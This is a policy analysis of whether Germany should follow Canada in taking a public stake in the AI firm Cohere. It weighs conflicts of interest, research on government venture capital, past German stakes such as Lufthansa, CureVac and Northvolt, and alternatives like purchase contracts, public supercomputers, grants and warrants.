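Many economists doubt that governments choose companies well. Officials don't risk their own money, and ministers like to be seen with founders. German ministers, for example, promoted Aleph Alpha less than a year before it stopped competing with OpenAI.

Politicians can also weaken their own bargaining position. About a year before the investment, industry minister Mélanie Joly said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion," according to Scott. That gave Cohere's negotiators good reason to think Canada would not walk away.

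Supporters can answer that private investors bought shares in the same round, so Canada wasn't alone in choosing Cohere. This is a fair answer for a small stake, although several of those investors had other reasons to back Cohere. It fails if Germany buys a quarter of the company without private investors buying alongside it.

### Could the money help more companies?

Matching Canada's investment in Cohere would cost Germany about €1.04 billion. That is slightly more than the whole budget of Scale-up Direct, a programme the government has announced through which KfW Capital, the venture capital arm of the state bank KfW, will invest in start-ups together with private fund managers. The programme has €1 billion to spend until the end of 2030, according to a Bundestag document. Canada's investment in Cohere is three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which has a similar purpose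 to Scale-up Direct.

Many other companies could use the money. More than 3,500 German start-ups were founded in 2025, and 27% of them have some connection to AI, according to the *Abschlussbericht* (final report) of the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a German commission on competition and AI. That is roughly 950 companies from one year.

Champagne replies that "scale matters", and he is right about frontier models. One company with a billion euros could perhaps train one, but a thousand companies with a million each could not. If Germany mainly wants better software for its public offices, however, a small company can build that on a free model, and funding many small companies gives the government more chances to find a good one.

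### What would happen to Mistral?

A public stake could also put rivals at a disadvantage, even if Germany follows the procurement rules. Suppose the government owned 4.5% of Cohere and a ministry was choosing between Cohere and Mistral for a contract worth €10 million a year. Investors value Cohere at about 51 times its recurring revenue. If they valued the new contract in the same way:

- increase in Cohere's value = €10 million × 51 = €510 million
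- government's share of the increase = €510 million × 4.5% = about €23 million

If the government chose Cohere, which it partly owns, it would make a paper gain of more than twice the contract's annual price. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because investors don't revalue a company for every contract, but it would always give the government a reason to favour Cohere. Mistral might reasonably suspect that it had lost for this reason, and other bidders might stop competing.

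The one-euro share creates no such incentive, since its value barely changes. The French state owns part of Mistral, a competitor of Cohere. If Germany bought a large stake in Cohere, each government would have money in a company competing for the other government's contracts. That would make the two governments' joint project with Mistral and SAP harder to run.

### Owner, customer and regulator

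Lucy Hargreaves of the policy group Build Canada points out that the Canadian government is starting to own companies that it also funds, buys from and regulates, as Soltys reported. These roles give it different interests. It wants low prices as a customer but profits from high ones as an owner. As a regulator, it should fine a company that breaks the rules, but the fine would lower the value of its own shares.

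Canada is already dealing with a case of this kind. Patrick Pichette sat on Cohere's board and was an investor at Inovia, one of Cohere's backers. In September 2026, Carney chose him to lead Digital Transformation Canada, an agency meant to use the government's purchasing power to support Canadian technology companies. In November, members of parliament questioned him about his ties to Cohere (McIntyre, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*, 2026). He said he had left the board when he took the job and that the agency's chief operating officer would handle decisions about Cohere. He was also moving his Inovia investments into a blind trust, which an outsider manages without telling the owner what it holds.

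These precautions help with Pichette's personal interests, but the government still has its own interest in Cohere. The chief operating officer works for Pichette and for a government that has promised Cohere up to C$1.6 billion. Even if Cohere's product were only the second best, that official would know that the prime minister would find it easier to explain choosing Cohere.

The German government controls only part of the regulation that applies to Cohere. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, so Berlin couldn't relax enforcement for Cohere's Command A+ model. National authorities supervise most other uses of AI. The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates electricity grids and telephone networks, as its main authority. If a government office used Cohere's North platform to help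 decide who gets a benefit, the agency might have to check whether the system met the law's requirements for high-risk uses.

The Bundesnetzagentur falls under the economics ministry, but the digital ministry supervises its telecoms work and drafted the German law on enforcing the AI Act. The government has not disclosed which ministry will hold the Cohere share. If the digital ministry does, the minister who promotes Cohere and manages the holding will also have influence over the agency that checks its products. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, which should rule out direct orders in individual cases. But a legally independent agency can still hesitate to embarrass a minister. Giving the share to the finance ministry would put more distance between the holding and the regulator, with almost no drawbacks.

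### What research on public venture capital has found

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), the best-known international study, supports small public stakes. It examined about 20,000 companies in 25 countries that had received venture capital from 2000 onwards. Companies with both private and government-sponsored backers raised more money than those with only private backers, and far more than those with only government-sponsored backers. They were also more likely to go public or be acquired, mostly because they had more money.

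They also found that markets where governments were more active had more companies with venture capital and more venture capital per company. This suggests that public money mostly added to private money rather than replacing it, but the study can't fully rule out that governments joined companies that were going to do well anyway. In a 2010 working paper, the three economists reported that companies that got a large part of their money from governments did worse than privately funded ones. Canada's 23% of the Series E looks moderate by that standard, but a German purchase of 25.1% with no other buyers looks large, because all the money would come from a government.

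A newer study, *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (Bai, Bernstein, Dev and colleagues, 2021), covers 755 government programmes around the world that finance young companies. Their combined budget in 2019 was $156 billion, about as much as conventional venture capital funds invested that year. Governments tended to start programmes when private venture capital was already plentiful, which weakens the claim that they fill a gap. Programmes that worked with private investors seemed to do more for innovation than those that didn't.

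Good companies may also avoid the state as a partner. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran an experiment with Chinese investors and fund managers who together managed nearly $1 trillion. Participants rated invented profiles of possible partners, with government ties assigned at random, knowing that the researchers would use their ratings to match them with real partners. The average fund manager disliked investors with government ties, and the most successful managers disliked them most. The main reason seemed to be fear of political interference. Germany and Canada interfere less than China does, so the effect is probably weaker there, but a German veto with unknown terms could still worry private investors.

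These studies mostly cover young companies and investments of a few million, so they provide little evidence about a company worth US$25 billion. They also count a sale as a success, even when the buyer is foreign. By the measure Brander, Du and Hellmann used, a profitable sale of Cohere to Microsoft would be a good result, even though Germany and Canada want to prevent such a sale.

### Lufthansa, CureVac and Northvolt

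Germany's own recent investments have had very mixed results:

| Company | Price and form | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa (2020) | €306 million for 20% of the shares, within a rescue package of up to €9 billion | Save the airline during the pandemic | The state sold its last shares in 2022 for a total of €1.07 billion, a profit of about €760 million |
| CureVac (2020) | €300 million for about 23% | Keep a vaccine developer in Germany | Its first Covid vaccine failed; BioNTech agreed in 2025 to buy the company at a price that valued the state's remaining 13% at about €145 million |
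| Northvolt (2023) | About €600 million through a convertible bond | Get a battery factory built in Schleswig-Holstein | The Swedish company went bankrupt in March 2025, and taxpayers had to cover KfW's loss |

Before interest, the profit on Lufthansa roughly equals the paper loss of about €155 million on CureVac plus the €600 million for Northvolt. Three cases prove little, and choosing different ones would change the total. For example, KfW paid €450 million for a quarter of the defence electronics company Hensoldt in 2021, and by mid-2025 the shares were worth more than four times that.

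The German state profited from its Lufthansa stake mostly because it bought the shares at a low price. It paid €2.56 per share, less than a third of the market price, because the airline couldn't raise the money elsewhere. Cohere has plenty of willing investors and its valuation has just tripled, so Germany would be buying at a record price.

CureVac is the closest comparison. In March 2020, German newspapers reported that the Trump administration had tried to secure the company's vaccine for the United States, though CureVac denied receiving an American offer. KfW bought its stake three months later. It got the ownership outcome it wanted, since another German company eventually bought CureVac, but it did not get a vaccine, because CureVac's first candidate was only about 48% effective. BioNTech, in which the state had bought no shares, had meanwhile developed one of the best vaccines in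 the world. Germany could likewise keep Cohere out of American ownership while another company builds a better model.

A bond is no safer than shares when a company runs out of money, as the Northvolt case shows. The federal government and Schleswig-Holstein had guaranteed Northvolt's bond in equal parts and had to reimburse KfW. Federal auditors later criticised the economics ministry for underestimating the risk. Private investors, including Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs, made the same mistake, so well-known co-investors wouldn't prove that Cohere is a good investment.

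### The American stake in Intel and the French stake in Mistral

In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 per share, when the market price was nearly $25. Intel was already due to receive this money as grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 per share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages such a sale without forbidding it.

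The US government's investment in Intel was very profitable at first. Intel's shares ended 2025 above $35, which made the stake worth more than $15 billion. A month after the government invested, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. Supporters can cite this as private money following public money, though Nvidia also planned to develop products with Intel.

Intel warned in a filing on the deal that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, where it earned about three quarters of its revenue. Cohere faces a similar risk because American customers provided more than half of its revenue in 2025, and some may hesitate to give their data to a company in which two foreign governments have a say.

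The French state's investment in Mistral is smaller and less publicized. Bpifrance, a public investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and later ones, including the September 2025 round, but the size of its stake is not public. A private company, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, set the terms of the 2025 round. Goldman reports that ASML led the round of about $2 billion, which valued Mistral at $14 billion, and signed a deal to use Mistral's AI in its products.

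This is close to the arrangement that did best in the research, in which public money played a minor role and a large private customer took most of the risk. American funds also own shares in Mistral, so its ownership isn't entirely European. But France has a national AI company with a strong European shareholder, without having made any single public investment on the scale of Canada's. Schwarz could do for Cohere what ASML did for Mistral, which weakens the case for adding a billion euros from the German state.

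### Other ways to get the same things

Most of what Germany wants from Cohere is available without owning shares:

| Aim | Most direct instrument | What ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries can keep using a model | Purchase contract with a permanent licence and a full copy | Very little |
| Germany can train its own models | Public computers that many developers can use | A share of one company's profits |
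| Research stays in the country | Grants that the recipient must spend in Germany | Possibly a veto over closing a research centre |
| No unwelcome buyer takes over | Investment screening | Possibly a veto on grounds other than security |
| Taxpayers share in the gains | Shares, or a right to buy them later | The gains themselves |

A large purchase contract can help a company as much as an investment. In December 2008, NASA gave SpaceX, which was close to running out of money, a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station. NASA got the flights and a reliable supplier without owning any of SpaceX. But it also got no share of the company's later value, which supports Mazzucato's side. A contract would also let German ministries pay only for software that works and switch to Mistral when the contract expires.

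Public computing capacity helps more than one developer. The German commission on competition and AI wants the country to catch up in cloud services and high-performance computing "now". JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, cost about €500 million to build and run for six years, and the EU paid half. Germany could have two such machines for less than the price of 5% of Cohere, and researchers at Aleph Alpha, its rivals and universities could all apply to use them. But computers age quickly and are useless without people who know how to train models.

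The evidence for research grants is unusually good. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied American companies that applied for small energy research grants. Officials had ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare companies just above the cut-off with almost identical ones just below it. A $150,000 grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. This is a cheap way to attract private money to small, early-stage companies, but a grant of that size would make no difference to Cohere.

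Takeover controls already exist and cost the government almost nothing, but they apply only when someone tries to buy a company, and mostly on security grounds. Export controls would help even less. They can stop a company from sending secret technology abroad, but anyone in the world can already download Kolibri and Command A+, and researchers can take what they know to another country.

Only the wish to share in Cohere's gains requires something like ownership, and even then the government doesn't have to buy shares now. As part of a large contract, it could ask for a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at today's price. Suppose Germany agreed to buy €200 million of software over five years and received a warrant over shares worth €100 million. If Cohere doubled in value, Germany could use the warrant to make €100 million. If Cohere's value fell, Germany would let the warrant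 expire and still have the software. Cohere would probably charge somewhat more for the software in return, and that extra cost is the most Germany could lose on the warrant.
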